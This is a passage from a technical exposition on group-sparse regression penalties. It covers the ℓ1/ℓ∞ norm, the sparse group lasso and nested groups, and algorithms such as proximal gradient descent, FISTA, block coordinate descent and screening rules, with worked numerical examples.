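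This leaves small coefficients unshrunk, even when they are only noise. If blood pressure has no effect in one hospital, that hospital's coefficient keeps its full random value as long as it is below the cap. A non-zero coefficient is therefore weak evidence that the variable matters there. Negahban and Wainwright count a regression as using a variable only if its coefficient reaches the maximum.

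The penalty can make the largest coefficients in a block exactly equal in magnitude. With two coefficients, if their magnitudes differ by more than θ, the larger one shrinks by θ and the smaller one stays the same. If they differ by less, both end up with the same magnitude, possibly zero. *A L-infinity Norm Synthetic Control Approach* (2025), which uses the penalty to weight comparison units when estimating the effect of a policy, contrasts this dependence on the gap with the lasso, which subtracts a constant, and ridge regression, which multiplies by a constant. Bach and colleagues call the preference for equal magnitudes a possible "undesired effect".

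The penalty also favours blocks whose signal is spread out, even more than the group lasso does. In the earlier example of 1,000 blocks of 16 coefficients, the ℓ1/ℓ∞ penalty needs a threshold of about 21 on the ℓ1 norm of u_g to let in about one false block. A block of 16 true coefficients equal to 2 has an ℓ1 norm of about 32 and enters easily. A block with one true coefficient of 5 and 15 zeros enters only about 6% of the time, compared with about half the time for the group lasso and 84% for the lasso.

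### A circle pressed towards a square

Unlike the Euclidean length, the maximum changes when the axes inside a block rotate. A vector of length 5 along one axis has a maximum of 5, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees lowers it to 3.54. With θ = 2, the operator shortens the vector to length 3 before the rotation and to 3.59 after it.

Now let u move around a circle of radius 5 in a block of two coefficients. Near an axis, the operator subtracts 2 from the larger coordinate and leaves the other unchanged. Between about 29 and 61 degrees from an axis, the coordinates differ by less than 2, and the operator makes them equal. The outputs for these inputs all point at exactly 45 degrees, with lengths between 3.38 and 3.59. The circle becomes a square with slightly bulging sides. Over a third of the circle maps onto the four diagonals, and this rises to more than three quarters when θ = 4.

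If the angle within the plane represents something, such as hue on a colour wheel, capping the largest coefficients erases distinctions near the diagonals. Entrywise soft-thresholding also distorts the angle, but by pulling vectors towards the axes.

The direction of u also determines whether the block is active. With θ = 2, a vector along an axis vanishes if its length is at most 2, but along a diagonal the limit is 1.41. In a block of 16 coefficients, a signal concentrated in one coordinate has to be four times as long as one spread evenly over all 16 to activate the block. The block could therefore be active for some points of a circular feature and inactive for others, depending only on the choice of axes.

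### How much overlap the penalty needs

Negahban and Wainwright asked when the penalty finds the right variables with fewer observations than the lasso. They studied two regressions with the same p candidate variables. Each regression has its own n observations, with independent standard Gaussian measurements. In each regression, s variables matter, and a fraction α of these matter in both. A block holds one variable's coefficients from the two regressions. The method succeeds if it finds the right variables, with the right signs, in both regressions.

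They proved that the outcome changes sharply from failure to success as n passes a threshold, which they compared with the known threshold for running a separate lasso on each regression:

- ℓ1/ℓ∞ penalty: n ≈ (4 − 3α) s log(p − (2 − α)s)
- Separate lassos: n ≈ 2 s log(p − s)

When s is small compared with p, the logarithms are almost equal, so the ratio of the observations the block penalty needs to those the lasso needs is about (4 − 3α)/2. This ratio is 1 at α = 2/3. The block penalty needs half as many observations as the lasso with complete overlap and twice as many with no overlap.

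The factor 4 − 3α comes from the subgradients. The penalty pulls each true coefficient towards zero, which leaves some of its effect in the residual, where it can correlate by chance with irrelevant columns. The risk grows with the sum of the squared pulls. A variable that matters in only one regression receives a pull of 1, and there are 2(1 − α)s of these. A shared variable with tied coefficients receives a pull of ½ in each regression, which contributes ¼ + ¼ = ½, and there are αs of these. The total is

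2(1 − α)s + αs/2 = (4 − 3α)s/2

The corresponding total for a single lasso is s. The block penalty has to control the total over both regressions, because an irrelevant variable enters when its absolute correlations in the two sum to more than λ. Tied coefficients lower the total, and unshared variables raise it.

Negahban and Wainwright tested the theory in simulations with 128, 256 and 512 variables, a tenth of them relevant in each regression, and measured how often the method recovered the right set. For overlaps of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, the success rate rose steeply near the predicted threshold at all three sizes. In a comparison over the full range of overlaps, the block penalty needed fewer observations than the lasso once the overlap exceeded about two thirds. With 512 variables, the predicted threshold is about 310 observations per regression for complete overlap and 960 for an overlap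 of 0.3, compared with about 630 for separate lassos.

This assumes that a shared variable has nearly the same magnitude in both regressions. If the magnitudes differ by more than λ for every shared variable, the penalty acts only on the larger coefficient, and the factor rises to at least 4 − 2α. The block penalty then needs more observations than the lasso when the overlap is partial, and has no advantage over it even when the overlap is complete.

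In *A Complete Analysis of the ℓ1,p Group-Lasso*, Vogt and Roth (2012) simulated 50 classification tasks with 500 features and 200 examples each. They drew the coefficients from a normal distribution, so the magnitudes were unequal, and varied the percentage of relevant features that the tasks shared. At 100%, the ℓ1/ℓ∞ penalty predicted about as well as the ℓ1/ℓ2 penalty and better than separate lassos. Its relative performance was worse at 75%, and at 50% and 30% it did worse than separate lassos. It never beat the ℓ1/ℓ2 penalty. On film ratings from 943 users, with one task per user, it was again the weakest of the group penalties.

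Vogt and Roth measured prediction error and pooled 50 tasks, whereas Negahban and Wainwright studied recovery of the right variables with two tasks, so the gain at complete overlap need not contradict Negahban and Wainwright's result. Both studies found that the penalty does harm when the tasks share too little.

### When equal magnitudes are a reasonable assumption

Obozinski and Bach (2012), in *Convex Relaxation for Combinatorial Penalties*, explain the choice between the ℓ1/ℓ∞ and ℓ1/ℓ2 norms as one of prior assumption. Both norms are convex substitutes for the number of active blocks. Combining that count with a bound on every coefficient's magnitude leads to the ℓ1/ℓ∞ norm, while adding a squared Euclidean penalty to the count leads to the ℓ1/ℓ2 norm. The ℓ1/ℓ∞ norm equals the count if all coefficients in the active blocks are 1 or −1, and it becomes less suitable as the magnitudes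 within a block vary more.

Their experiments support this reading, although they used overlapping blocks. In one, 160 neighbouring coefficients out of 256 were non-zero. When these had the same value, the ℓ∞ version estimated them with clearly lower squared error than the other methods, probably because setting coefficients equal pools their estimates. When they varied widely, its error was slightly higher. The ℓ2 version was usually better at finding which coefficients were non-zero.

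Equal magnitudes are plausible when a block contains repeated measurements of one effect in the same units, as it might for five hospitals that treat similar patients and measure blood pressure the same way. The signs can still differ, since the penalty ignores them. Equal magnitudes are much less plausible if one hospital predicts length of stay and another predicts cost, because the coefficients then depend on the units of the outcomes.

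There is usually no reason to expect the coordinates of a subspace to have equal magnitudes. For a point on a circle, the cosine and sine have equal magnitudes at only four angles, and rotating the axes changes those angles. Current autoencoders with subspace-valued latents do not gate a block by its largest absolute coefficient.

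## The sparse group lasso, which also zeroes coefficients inside a surviving block

The penalties of the last two sections choose among blocks, but not among the coefficients inside one. An active block generally keeps all of its coefficients, which is a drawback if the blocks are biological pathways and only a few genes in each pathway matter. As *Dual Feature Reduction for the Sparse-group Lasso and its Adaptive Variant* (2024) points out, the model then contains many noisy variables. The sparse group lasso adds an ℓ1 term, so that single coefficients can vanish too:

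minimise over z: ½‖y − Σ A_g z_g‖₂² + (1 − α)λ Σ w_g‖z_g‖₂ + αλ‖z‖₁

The mixing parameter α ranges from 0, which gives the group lasso, to 1, which gives the lasso. Friedman and colleagues proposed the objective in a 2010 note, with a separate weight for each term. Sprechmann and colleagues studied the same penalty in signal processing that year. Simon, Friedman and colleagues (2013) developed the method further in *A Sparse-Group Lasso*, where a single α divides λ between the two terms.

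For a block of two coefficients, the points with a penalty of at most 1 form a diamond with bulging sides. The ℓ1 term creates the corners on the axes, which produce zeros inside the block, and the Euclidean term curves the sides outward.

### Two thresholds in a fixed order

Suppose once more that a block has orthonormal columns and that least squares would give it the coefficients u. Write κ = αλ for the entrywise threshold and θ = (1 − α)λw_g for the block threshold. The problem for the block is

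minimise over z: ½‖u − z‖₂² + κ‖z‖₁ + θ‖z‖₂

Friedman and colleagues give the solution in closed form. Every coordinate of u is soft-thresholded at κ, and then block soft-thresholding at θ is applied to the result. With κ = 1 and θ = 2, the input (0.5, 4) first becomes (0, 3). This has length 3, so the second step multiplies it by 1 − 2/3 and gives (0, 1).

| Input u | After the entrywise threshold, κ = 1 | After the block threshold, θ = 2 |
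|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 4) | (0, 3) | (0, 1) |
| (1.5, 4) | (0.5, 3) | (0.17, 1.03) |
| (3, 4) | (2, 3) | (0.89, 1.34) |
| (2.4, 2.4) | (1.4, 1.4) | (0, 0) |

It is not obvious that two separate minimisations should solve the joint problem. To see why they do, let v be the result of the first step and z the result of the second. Each step satisfies its own optimality condition:

- u − v = κt, where t is a subgradient of the ℓ1 norm at v.
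- v − z = θs, where s is a subgradient of the Euclidean length at z.

Adding the two equations gives u − z = κt + θs. This is the optimality condition of the joint problem if t is a subgradient of the ℓ1 norm at z as well as at v. It is, because the second step either rescales v by a positive factor or sets it to zero. If z is a positive multiple of v, the two vectors have the same signs and zeros, which fully determine the subgradients of the ℓ1 norm. If z is zero, every vector with entries between −1 and 1 is a subgradient, and t is such a vector. The objective is strictly convex, so z is its only minimizer.

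The reverse order fails because entrywise thresholding changes the vector's direction, and the subgradient of the Euclidean length depends on that direction. For the input (1.5, 4), block soft-thresholding first gives (0.80, 2.13), and the entrywise step then gives (0, 1.13). The first coefficient becomes zero even though it initially exceeded κ. The objective is 8.63, compared with 8.58 in the correct order.

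*Asymptotic Statistical Analysis of Sparse Group LASSO via Approximate Message Passing Algorithm* (2021) derives the operator from a more general proposition, in which the ℓ1 norm can be replaced by any convex function whose value scales by the same positive factor as its argument. The maximum norm is one such function.

When the columns are not orthonormal, the closed form no longer holds, but the test for a zero block has the same form. The block is zero exactly when A_gᵀr₋g equals κt + θs for some t with entries between −1 and 1 and some s of length at most 1. The t that leaves the shortest remainder shrinks each entry toward zero by up to κ. This remainder is the soft-thresholded vector, so the block is zero exactly when that vector has length at most θ. Take the earlier block of four columns, each with an inner product of 0.9 with the residual, and set λ and the block's weight to 1.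 The group lasso includes this block, the lasso excludes it, and the sparse group lasso includes it as long as α is below 0.8.

### Nested groups

The sparse group lasso penalizes two levels of nested groups, the blocks and the single coefficients inside them. *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, by Jenatton, Mairal, Obozinski and Bach, covers any number of levels, provided that any two groups are either disjoint or nested. It shows that the proximal operator of the whole penalty can be computed by applying each group's operator once, with inner groups before the groups that contain them.

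Their proof is based on what each group subtracts from u. In the example, the entrywise step subtracts (0.5, 1), the block step subtracts (0, 2), and (0, 1) is left. Each subtracted piece has to be optimal given all the others, which would normally take many rounds of adjustment. When the groups are nested and processed in the right order, the earlier pieces stay optimal after the later steps, so one round is enough. This holds if all groups use the Euclidean length or all use the maximum norm. Jenatton and colleagues show that it fails in general for ℓq norms when q is not 1, 2 or ∞. *Learning efficient sparse and low rank models* (2012) notes that there is no efficient way to compute the operator when groups overlap without being nested.

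A third level could be a family of related pathways. Suppose the family has a threshold of 0.5 and contains the block (0.5, 4) and a second block, (1, 1). The first two steps turn these blocks into (0, 1) and (0, 0), and the family step then shrinks the remaining nonzero coefficient from 1 to 0.5. Jenatton and colleagues used such trees to denoise images with wavelets and to learn hierarchies of topics from text.

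### How much the survivors shrink

Each level of nesting shrinks the surviving coefficients again. In the sparse group lasso, the entrywise threshold reduces the coefficient of 4 to 3, and the block threshold then reduces it to 1.

Whether this shrinkage is worse than the lasso's depends on the block's weight w_g and on how many coefficients survive. If m coefficients of equal size survive, each shrinks by αλ + (1 − α)λw_g/√m. With w_g = 1, a single surviving coefficient shrinks by λ at every α, the same as under the lasso, while 16 equal surviving coefficients each shrink by λ/4 under the group lasso and by 5λ/8 at α = ½. But with the usual weight, the square root of the block's size, a single surviving coefficient in a block of 16 shrinks by 2.5λ at α = ½. The shrinkage is therefore heaviest for one strong coefficient in a large block, a case that the ℓ1 term is meant to handle.

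Jenatton and colleagues also consider a version of the penalty that counts the active groups instead of summing their norms. The calculation again runs from inner to outer groups, but it doesn't shrink the values that survive, so a coefficient of 4 that isn't zeroed remains 4.

### When zeros inside a block are useful

The ℓ1 term helps when only some members of a block carry signal. In the earlier example of 1,000 blocks of 16 orthonormal columns with noise of standard deviation 1, an entrywise threshold of 2 and a block threshold of about 2.1 let in one false block. A block with one true coefficient of 5 and 15 zeros then enters about 83% of the time, nearly as often as under the lasso, compared with about half the time under the group lasso. On average, fewer than one of the 15 false coefficients exceeds the entrywise threshold, whereas the group lasso keeps all 15 whenever the block enters.

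The sparse group lasso loses power, however, when the signal is spread out. It selects a block of 16 coefficients equal to 2 about 78% of the time, while the group lasso almost always selects it. Even when the block is selected, the entrywise threshold sets about half of its true coefficients to zero.

In their 2010 note, Friedman and colleagues tested a mixture of both situations. They simulated 200 observations of 100 variables in ten blocks of ten. The last five blocks had no effect, and in the first five the number of non-zero coefficients fell from ten in the first block to one or two in the fifth. They counted the misclassified blocks and the misclassified coefficients, and judged the sparse group lasso an effective compromise between the lasso and the group lasso. Simon and colleagues later compared the three methods on gene expression data, according to *Proximal Iterative Hard Thresholding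 Algorithm for Sparse Group ℓ0-Regularized Optimization* (2025).

A more recent simulation gives exact counts. Liang, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *sparsegl*, the description of a software package for the method, generated 100 observations of 200 independent Gaussian variables in 40 blocks of five, with noise of standard deviation 1. Two blocks had five non-zero coefficients each, all 5 or all −5. Two more had three non-zero coefficients and two zeros, and the other 36 blocks were empty. The truth was therefore 16 non-zero coefficients in four blocks. They fitted the model at 100 values of λ, including these:

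| λ | Non-zero coefficients | Active blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.629 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.197 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.064 | 19 | 4 |
| 0.020 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.006 | 111 | 23 |

The number of active blocks is right over a wide range of λ, but the ℓ1 term zeroes almost no coefficients inside them. When four active blocks of five have twenty non-zero coefficients, they contain no zeros, and at λ = 0.064 the active blocks contain only one zero.

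The likely reason is that the entrywise threshold αλ was too low. Noise alone gives an irrelevant coefficient a standard deviation of about 0.1 in this design, so a threshold of 0.064 would leave many of these coefficients nonzero even at α = 1. Liang and colleagues left α at the package's default. Cross-validation, which selects the λ that predicts held-out data best, gave λ = 0.01. This value lies between the last two rows of the table, where the model already contains too many blocks.

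The same example shows some shrinkage. The estimate of one coefficient, whose true value is 5, was 4.71 with λ = 0.02 and 4.63 with λ = 0.03. Sampling error explains part of the difference from 5, but the drop from 4.71 to 4.63 comes from the larger penalty, since both fits use the same data.

The sparse group lasso also depends on having useful blocks. *Guiding adaptive shrinkage by co-data to improve regression-based prediction and feature selection* (2024) compared it with a lasso that gives each block its own penalty weight but never selects whole blocks. The comparison used between three and 99 blocks, and the sparse group lasso chose variables better only when there were many. *A Sparse-Group Pliable Lasso* (Davoudabadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) extended the penalty to interactions between variables. In one of its two applications, the benefit depended on how well the preset blocks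 matched the signal.

### When the axes are arbitrary

A zero for one coefficient inside a block is informative only if that coefficient has a meaning of its own. Liang and colleagues' analysis of a survey on trust in experts during the Covid-19 pandemic has one block where this holds and another where it doesn't. The first has a coefficient for each US state, measured as a deviation from the average, so a zero means that the state is not unusual. The second describes the curved effect of local illness with ten spline functions, and a zero for one of them has no comparable meaning. *Sparse group lasso and high dimensional multinomial classification* (Vincent and Hansen, 2012) defines a penalty with a separate ℓ1 weight for every coefficient. These weights may be zero, so an analyst can apply the ℓ1 penalty to the state coefficients but not to the spline coefficients.

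The coordinates of a subspace are usually of the second kind, because rotating a block's axes does not change what it can reconstruct. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) points out that a linear predictor that reads all the coordinates can adapt to such a rotation, while one restricted to a few may get worse.

The effect of the ℓ1 term also depends on the axes. If u moves around a circle of radius 5 in a two-coordinate block, with κ = 1 and θ = 2, the smaller coordinate has magnitude below 1 and is set to zero whenever u is within 11.5 degrees of an axis. About a quarter of the circle collapses onto four directions, and every other point except those on the diagonals moves towards an axis. If the angle stands for hue, colours near the same axis become indistinguishable except for small differences in length.

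Whether a block is active also depends on the vector's direction relative to the axes. In a block of 16 coordinates with the same thresholds, a vector along one axis becomes zero if its length is at most 3, but the limit is 6 for a vector spread evenly over all 16 coordinates.

Training the decoder does not necessarily solve the problem. If the points lie evenly around a circle, the average ℓ1 norm is the same for every choice of axes, so the penalty distorts the code without helping to select the axes. The ℓ1 term could help if the subspace has natural axes, for example because two independent concepts ended up in the same block. Rotating the axes to match the concepts would then lower the penalty.

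If the dictionary can grow, the ℓ1 penalty can also fragment features, which Dalili and Mahdavi trace to the residual that soft-thresholding leaves. In a plane with orthonormal axes, a point whose coordinates both exceed κ leaves a residual of κ in each. The inner product of this residual with a new unit direction halfway between the axes is 1.41κ. Because this exceeds κ, using the new direction lowers the loss, even though the original two already span the plane.

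The group lasso removes this incentive. Its residual has length θ, so no unit direction has an inner product above θ with it, and a new block with a weight of 1 stays at zero. Adding an ℓ1 term restores the incentive for any κ above zero. For a point on the diagonal, the residual has length 1.41κ + θ, while a new block with a single direction along that diagonal enters once its inner product with the residual exceeds κ + θ.

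Some blocks may still need fewer dimensions than they have. To reduce the number of dimensions in use, Dalili and Mahdavi penalise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. This penalty doesn't favour particular coordinates, because rotating the axes leaves the singular values unchanged.

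## Algorithms that set whole blocks to zero

When columns in different blocks are correlated, an algorithm for the group lasso has to apply block soft-thresholding repeatedly and update the residual in between. One pass is not enough because whether a block should be zero depends on how much the other blocks already explain.

General-purpose methods handle group-sparse penalties badly. Subgradient descent takes small steps against any subgradient of the objective. Bach and colleagues note that it converges slowly and that its solutions are usually not sparse, since a step lands on exactly zero only by coincidence. Standard solvers for cone programs are very precise, but they are too slow or need too much memory for large problems. The two methods below instead use the penalty's proximal operator, so their iterates contain exact zeros.

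Suppose two blocks each have two orthonormal columns, and A₁ᵀA₂ is 0.5 times the identity matrix. Let y = A₁(3, 4), so only the first block contributes to the signal. The correlations with y are A₁ᵀy = (3, 4), of length 5, and A₂ᵀy = (1.5, 2), of length 2.5. With λ = 2 and both weights equal to 1, thresholding each block once gives lengths of 3 and 0.5, so both blocks are active. In the true solution, the first block has length 3 and the second is zero.

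### Proximal gradient descent

Let z be the current coefficients and r = y − Az the residual. The gradient of the squared error at z is −Aᵀr. Proximal gradient descent replaces the squared error with its linear approximation at z, adds a term that penalises moving far from z, and keeps the group penalty as it is:

minimise over z′: −(Aᵀr)ᵀ(z′ − z) + (1/2η)‖z′ − z‖₂² + λ Σ w_g‖z′_g‖₂

Here η is the step size. Multiplying by η and completing the square gives the same problem in another form, up to a constant:

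minimise over z′: ½‖z′ − (z + ηAᵀr)‖₂² + ηλ Σ w_g‖z′_g‖₂

This is the proximal operator of the penalty, applied to the result of an ordinary gradient step. It acts on each block separately, so one iteration has three steps:

1. Compute the residual, r = y − Az.
2. Take a gradient step in every block, v_g = z_g + ηA_gᵀr.
3. Block soft-threshold each v_g at ηλw_g to get the new z_g.

The threshold ηλw_g has to include the step size η. If an iteration leaves z unchanged, the gradient step must lengthen each non-zero block z_g by the amount that the threshold removes, so ηA_gᵀr = ηλw_g · z_g/‖z_g‖. For a zero block, ‖ηA_gᵀr‖ ≤ ηλw_g. The step size cancels in both cases, leaving the optimality conditions of the group lasso. If the threshold were λw_g, the iterations would solve a problem with penalty weight λ/η. In the example with η = 2/3, the first block would end up with length 2 rather than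 3.

The usual step size is 1/L, where L is the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA. In the example, AᵀA has eigenvalues 0.5 and 1.5, so η = 2/3 and the threshold is 4/3. All vectors in the example are multiples of (0.6, 0.8), which means that their lengths are enough to follow the calculation. Starting from zero, the lengths of the two blocks are:

| Iteration | After the gradient step | After the threshold, 4/3 |
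|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.33 and 1.67 | 2 and 0.33 |
| 2 | 3.89 and 1.11 | 2.56 and 0 |
| 3 | 4.19 and 0.81 | 2.85 and 0 |
| 4 | 4.28 and 0.72 | 2.95 and 0 |

The first iteration makes the second block nonzero because the residual is still y. By the second iteration, the first block explains part of y, the second block's correlation with the residual is only 1.17, and soft-thresholding sets the second block to zero. From then on, the first block's distance from 3 shrinks by a factor of three at each iteration.

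A step that is too large can prevent convergence. With η = 2, the first iteration gives lengths of 6 and 1, the second returns both blocks to zero, and the cycle repeats forever. But 1/L is often smaller than necessary. Qin, Scheinberg and Goldfarb (2010), in *Efficient Block-coordinate Descent Algorithms for the Group Lasso*, note that it is usually very small, so most implementations search for a larger step. These implementations start with a large η and reduce it by a constant factor until the squared error at the new point is no higher than its quadratic approximation there.

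### Acceleration and rates of convergence

After T iterations with a suitable step size, the objective exceeds its minimum by at most a constant divided by T. Accelerated versions reduce this bound to a constant divided by T², which Bach and colleagues describe as optimal for methods that use only gradients. Reducing the bound by a factor of 100 therefore takes 100 times as many iterations with the basic method and ten times as many with the accelerated one.

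The best-known accelerated version is FISTA, which Beck and Teboulle published in 2009. It takes the gradient step from a point slightly beyond the current iterate, in the direction of the last move:

z̃ = z_new + m(z_new − z_old)

The factor m starts at zero and grows towards 1 on a fixed schedule. Each iteration takes almost the same amount of computation as before, and the thresholding step is unchanged.

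In the two-block example, the first two iterations are the same with and without acceleration. In the third, FISTA brings the first block to length 2.94, compared with 2.85 for the basic method. It then overshoots, reaching 3.03 after five iterations, while the basic method reaches 2.98. Overshooting is common with acceleration, and the objective can rise from one iteration to the next. Bach and colleagues add that the basic method's iterates converge to a solution, while only the objective is guaranteed to converge for the accelerated method.

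Both methods converge faster when the squared error is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction. Their error then shrinks by a constant factor per iteration, as it does in the example. If A has more columns than rows, some directions have no curvature, and only the slower general rates are guaranteed.

### Block coordinate descent

Proximal gradient descent changes all blocks at once, based on the same residual. Block coordinate descent instead solves for one block at a time and updates the residual before moving on to the next. For each block g:

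1. Add the block's own contribution back to the residual, r₋g = r + A_gz_g.
2. If ‖A_gᵀr₋g‖ ≤ λw_g, set the block to zero.
3. Otherwise, minimise the objective over this block while holding the others fixed.
4. Subtract the block's new contribution to get the new residual.

A sweep is one pass through all the blocks. When a block's columns are orthonormal, the third step is block soft-thresholding of A_gᵀr₋g at λw_g, with no step size to choose.

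In the example, the first block has u₁ = (3, 4) and becomes (1.8, 2.4), of length 3. The second block's correlation with the remaining residual is

(1.5, 2) − 0.5 · (1.8, 2.4) = (0.6, 0.8)

This has length 1, which is below 2, so the second block stays at zero. The first sweep reaches the exact solution, so a second sweep changes nothing.

The second block's correlation with y has length 2.5, which exceeds the threshold, but only because its columns correlate with those of the first block. Once the first block is in the model, too little of y remains for the second to explain. Statisticians call this explaining away. A single thresholding pass over Aᵀy can't detect it, because the pass compares each block with y without accounting for what the other blocks already explain. This matters for autoencoders because their encoders compute codes in one pass, as a later section discusses.

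Raising the threshold above 2.5 would exclude the second block here, but it would also exclude a block that contributes its own signal of length 2.5. The two cases look identical in Aᵀy and differ only in the residual.

The order of the blocks affects the intermediate steps but not the solution. If the second block is updated first, it gets length 0.5, and the first block then gets length 2.75. The next sweep sets the second block to zero, because its correlation has fallen to 1.125, and then sets the first block to length 3.

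The block updates alone are therefore not a reliable test of convergence at the end of a sweep. Yu and Jin (2026), in *Norm-equation methods for structured group-penalized regression*, compute how far later updates in a sweep disturb the optimality conditions of earlier blocks. If the second block is updated first, its condition holds exactly after that update, but the first block's move from 0 to 2.75 then shifts the second block's correlation by half of that, 1.375. Adding such shifts to any error in the block updates gives a bound on the error of the whole solution. Yu and Jin also prove that, under standard conditions on the noise and the columns, the algorithm can stop when this bound is a small fraction of λ, because further sweeps would not improve the usual statistical error rates.

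### When block-by-block updates converge

Updating one block at a time can fail when the penalty ties blocks together. Consider

minimise over a and b: ½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)² + 2|a − b|

The objective reaches its minimum of zero at a = b = 1. But if coordinate descent starts at a = b = 0, it stays there, because changing either variable alone increases the penalty for being unequal faster than it reduces the misfit.

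The group lasso avoids this problem because each term of its penalty involves a single block. Any kink therefore lies within one block, and Bach and colleagues explain that this separability is enough for convergence. A penalty term that couples several blocks breaks the condition. Those blocks might then be strong enough to enter the model together, even though each is too weak to enter alone.

Tseng proved convergence for exact block updates in 2001. Tseng and Yun later extended the result to approximate updates, which replace the block's matrix A_gᵀA_g with a simpler matrix H. Their method converges if the eigenvalues of H stay between two fixed positive numbers and a line search ensures the objective falls enough at each update. If H is the identity divided by a step size, the update is a proximal gradient step for one block. Qin and colleagues show that exact updates fit the same framework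 when the columns of each block are linearly independent. If they are not, adding a small multiple of the identity to A_gᵀA_g makes the updates fit.

Strong correlation between columns slows block coordinate descent, as it does proximal gradient descent. Proximal gradient descent is better suited to parallel hardware because each iteration can process all blocks at once, whereas block coordinate descent updates them in turn. Qin and colleagues tried updating all blocks from the same residual, with a separate step size for each, but on a single processor this was slower than updating them in turn.

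### Updating a block with correlated columns

Yu and Jin prove that block soft-thresholding gives the exact update for every input if and only if the columns of the block are orthogonal and of equal length, so that A_gᵀA_g = cI. The update is then the thresholded A_gᵀr₋g divided by c.

The condition holds automatically in some multi-task problems. In the infrared study, all 14 responses share the same measurements. A wavelength's 14 columns therefore contain the same numbers, which makes them equally long, and each applies to a different response, which makes them orthogonal. Qin and colleagues use this property in a version of their algorithm for recovering several signals that are non-zero in the same positions.

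In other cases, the analyst could orthonormalise the columns and accept the changed penalty, as Simon and Tibshirani recommend. Yang and Hastie (2024), in *A Fast and Scalable Pathwise-Solver for Group Lasso and Elastic Net*, regard that change as a mathematical convenience that does not solve the original problem.

Solving the original problem exactly takes a search over one number, the length of the solution. For an active block, write p = A_gᵀr₋g and h = ‖z_g‖. The solution is then the ridge solution from earlier, with strength λw_g/h. To find h, express p in the eigenvectors of A_gᵀA_g, with components p_i and eigenvalues γ_i, and require the ridge solution to have length h:

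Σ p_i² / (γ_i h + λw_g)² = 1

The left side falls as h grows. At h = 0 it equals ‖p‖²/(λw_g)², which is above 1 exactly when the zero test leaves the block active. The equation therefore has one solution h for each active block, and a root-finding method such as Newton's locates it quickly.

For example, take the two blood-pressure columns with inner product 0.8. The eigenvalues are 1.8 along the sum of the two pressures and 0.2 along their difference. Suppose p has a component of 3 along the sum and 1 along the difference, and λw_g = 2. The equation is then

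9/(1.8h + 2)² + 1/(0.2h + 2)² = 1

Newton's method, starting from h = 0, gives 0.37, 0.65, 0.76 and 0.77, the last of which is correct to two decimals. The resulting coefficients are 0.68 along the sum and 0.36 along the difference. The solution therefore points 28 degrees away from the sum. The vector p points 18 degrees away from it, and block soft-thresholding would have kept that angle.

Qin and colleagues apply Newton's method to a rearranged equation, based on the reciprocal of the square root of the left side. The rearranged equation is closer to linear in h, and in the example Newton's method reaches 0.77 in two steps. Qin and colleagues report that it usually takes fewer than five steps, whatever the size of the problem. The eigenvectors need to be computed only once per block, but the computation grows with the cube of the block size, so they switch to a gradient step for blocks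 of more than 200 columns.

Several groups found this search independently. Puig, Wiesel and Hero presented it in 2009 in *A Multidimensional Shrinkage-Thresholding Operator*. *Multidimensional Shrinkage-Thresholding Operator and Group LASSO Penalties* (Tibau Puig, Wiesel and colleagues, 2011) derives it from the dual problem and shows that the result is either zero or a ridge solution. Foygel and Drton use the same search in *Exact block-wise optimization in group lasso and sparse group lasso* (2010) and extend it to the sparse group lasso, where their method searches over the possible signs of the coefficients.

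Yu and Jin avoid the search over signs. They fix the ridge strength a, solve a lasso with that much ridge added, and call the solution z(a). They prove that a‖z(a)‖ never decreases as a grows, so bisection can find the value of a at which a‖z(a)‖ = λw_g. A rough lasso solution is often enough at each step, because it only has to show whether a is too high or too low.

### Exact updates against gradient steps

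Taking one proximal gradient step per block is simpler than solving for the block exactly. Liang and colleagues do this in their sparse group lasso package, replacing A_gᵀA_g with its largest eigenvalue times the identity, which restores the closed form.

Qin and colleagues timed both options on a laptop, running each until the objective was within 0.00001 of a reference value. The gradient version searched for a separate step size in every block. The times are in seconds, with the number of sweeps in brackets:

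| Data | Blocks | One gradient step per block | Exact block update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 32 columns | 16 | 0.18 (20) | 0.33 (8) |
| Simulated, 250 columns | 100 | 0.66 (27) | 0.50 (21) |
| Simulated, 10,000 columns | 242 | 76.3 (451) | 52.6 (316) |
| Simulated, 20,000 columns | 438 | 153 (232) | 99.7 (147) |
| Breast cancer genes, 28,459 columns | 878 | 26.0 (156) | 24.4 (165) |

Exact updates saved about a third of the time on the two largest simulated problems, but little on the gene data. On the smallest problem they needed fewer sweeps but took longer. Choosing blocks at random, favoring those with larger eigenvalues, cut the time on the gene data to 17.8 seconds but roughly doubled it on the two largest simulated problems.

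Yang and Hastie found a much larger difference when they compared methods on a single block. Newton's method was 10 to 1,000 times faster than the basic and accelerated proximal methods, which often failed to converge within 10,000 iterations when the block was large. Their test blocks had eigenvalues spread randomly between 0 and 1, so some directions had almost no curvature, which slows gradient methods. Requiring them to solve each block to high precision adds to the running time, whereas Qin and colleagues' gradient version takes only one step on a block before moving on.

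For the sparse group lasso, the speed advantage of the one-dimensional search depends on the solver used for its inner lasso problem. Yu and Jin tested 20 combinations of block size and correlation, with blocks of five to 20 columns. Their search was the fastest method in all 20 when it used coordinate descent. It was generally less competitive with proximal gradient steps, and FISTA applied directly to the block remained competitive for larger blocks. All the methods gave practically the same coefficients, so the choice affects only the running time.

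### Skipping blocks with screening rules

Most blocks in a sparse solution are zero, and testing them in every sweep wastes time. Screening rules identify blocks that the algorithm can leave out. They are especially useful when the problem must be solved for many values of λ. Analysts rarely know the right λ in advance, so they usually start at the smallest value for which every block is zero and solve the problem for a decreasing series of values, using each solution as the starting point for the next.

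The sequential strong rule takes the residual r′ from the solution at the previous value λ′ and discards block g at the new value λ if

‖A_gᵀr′‖ < w_g(2λ − λ′)

The rule assumes that the length of A_gᵀr grows by no more than w_g(λ′ − λ) when the penalty weight falls from λ′ to λ. If so, this length stays below the threshold w_gλ for every discarded block. In the two-block example at λ′ = 2.5, the first block has length 2.5 and the second block's correlation with the residual has length 1.25. The limit for λ = 2 is 1.5, so the rule correctly discards the second block. Going directly from λ′ = 5 to λ = 2 would make the limit negative, and the rule could not discard any block. It therefore works best with closely spaced values of λ.

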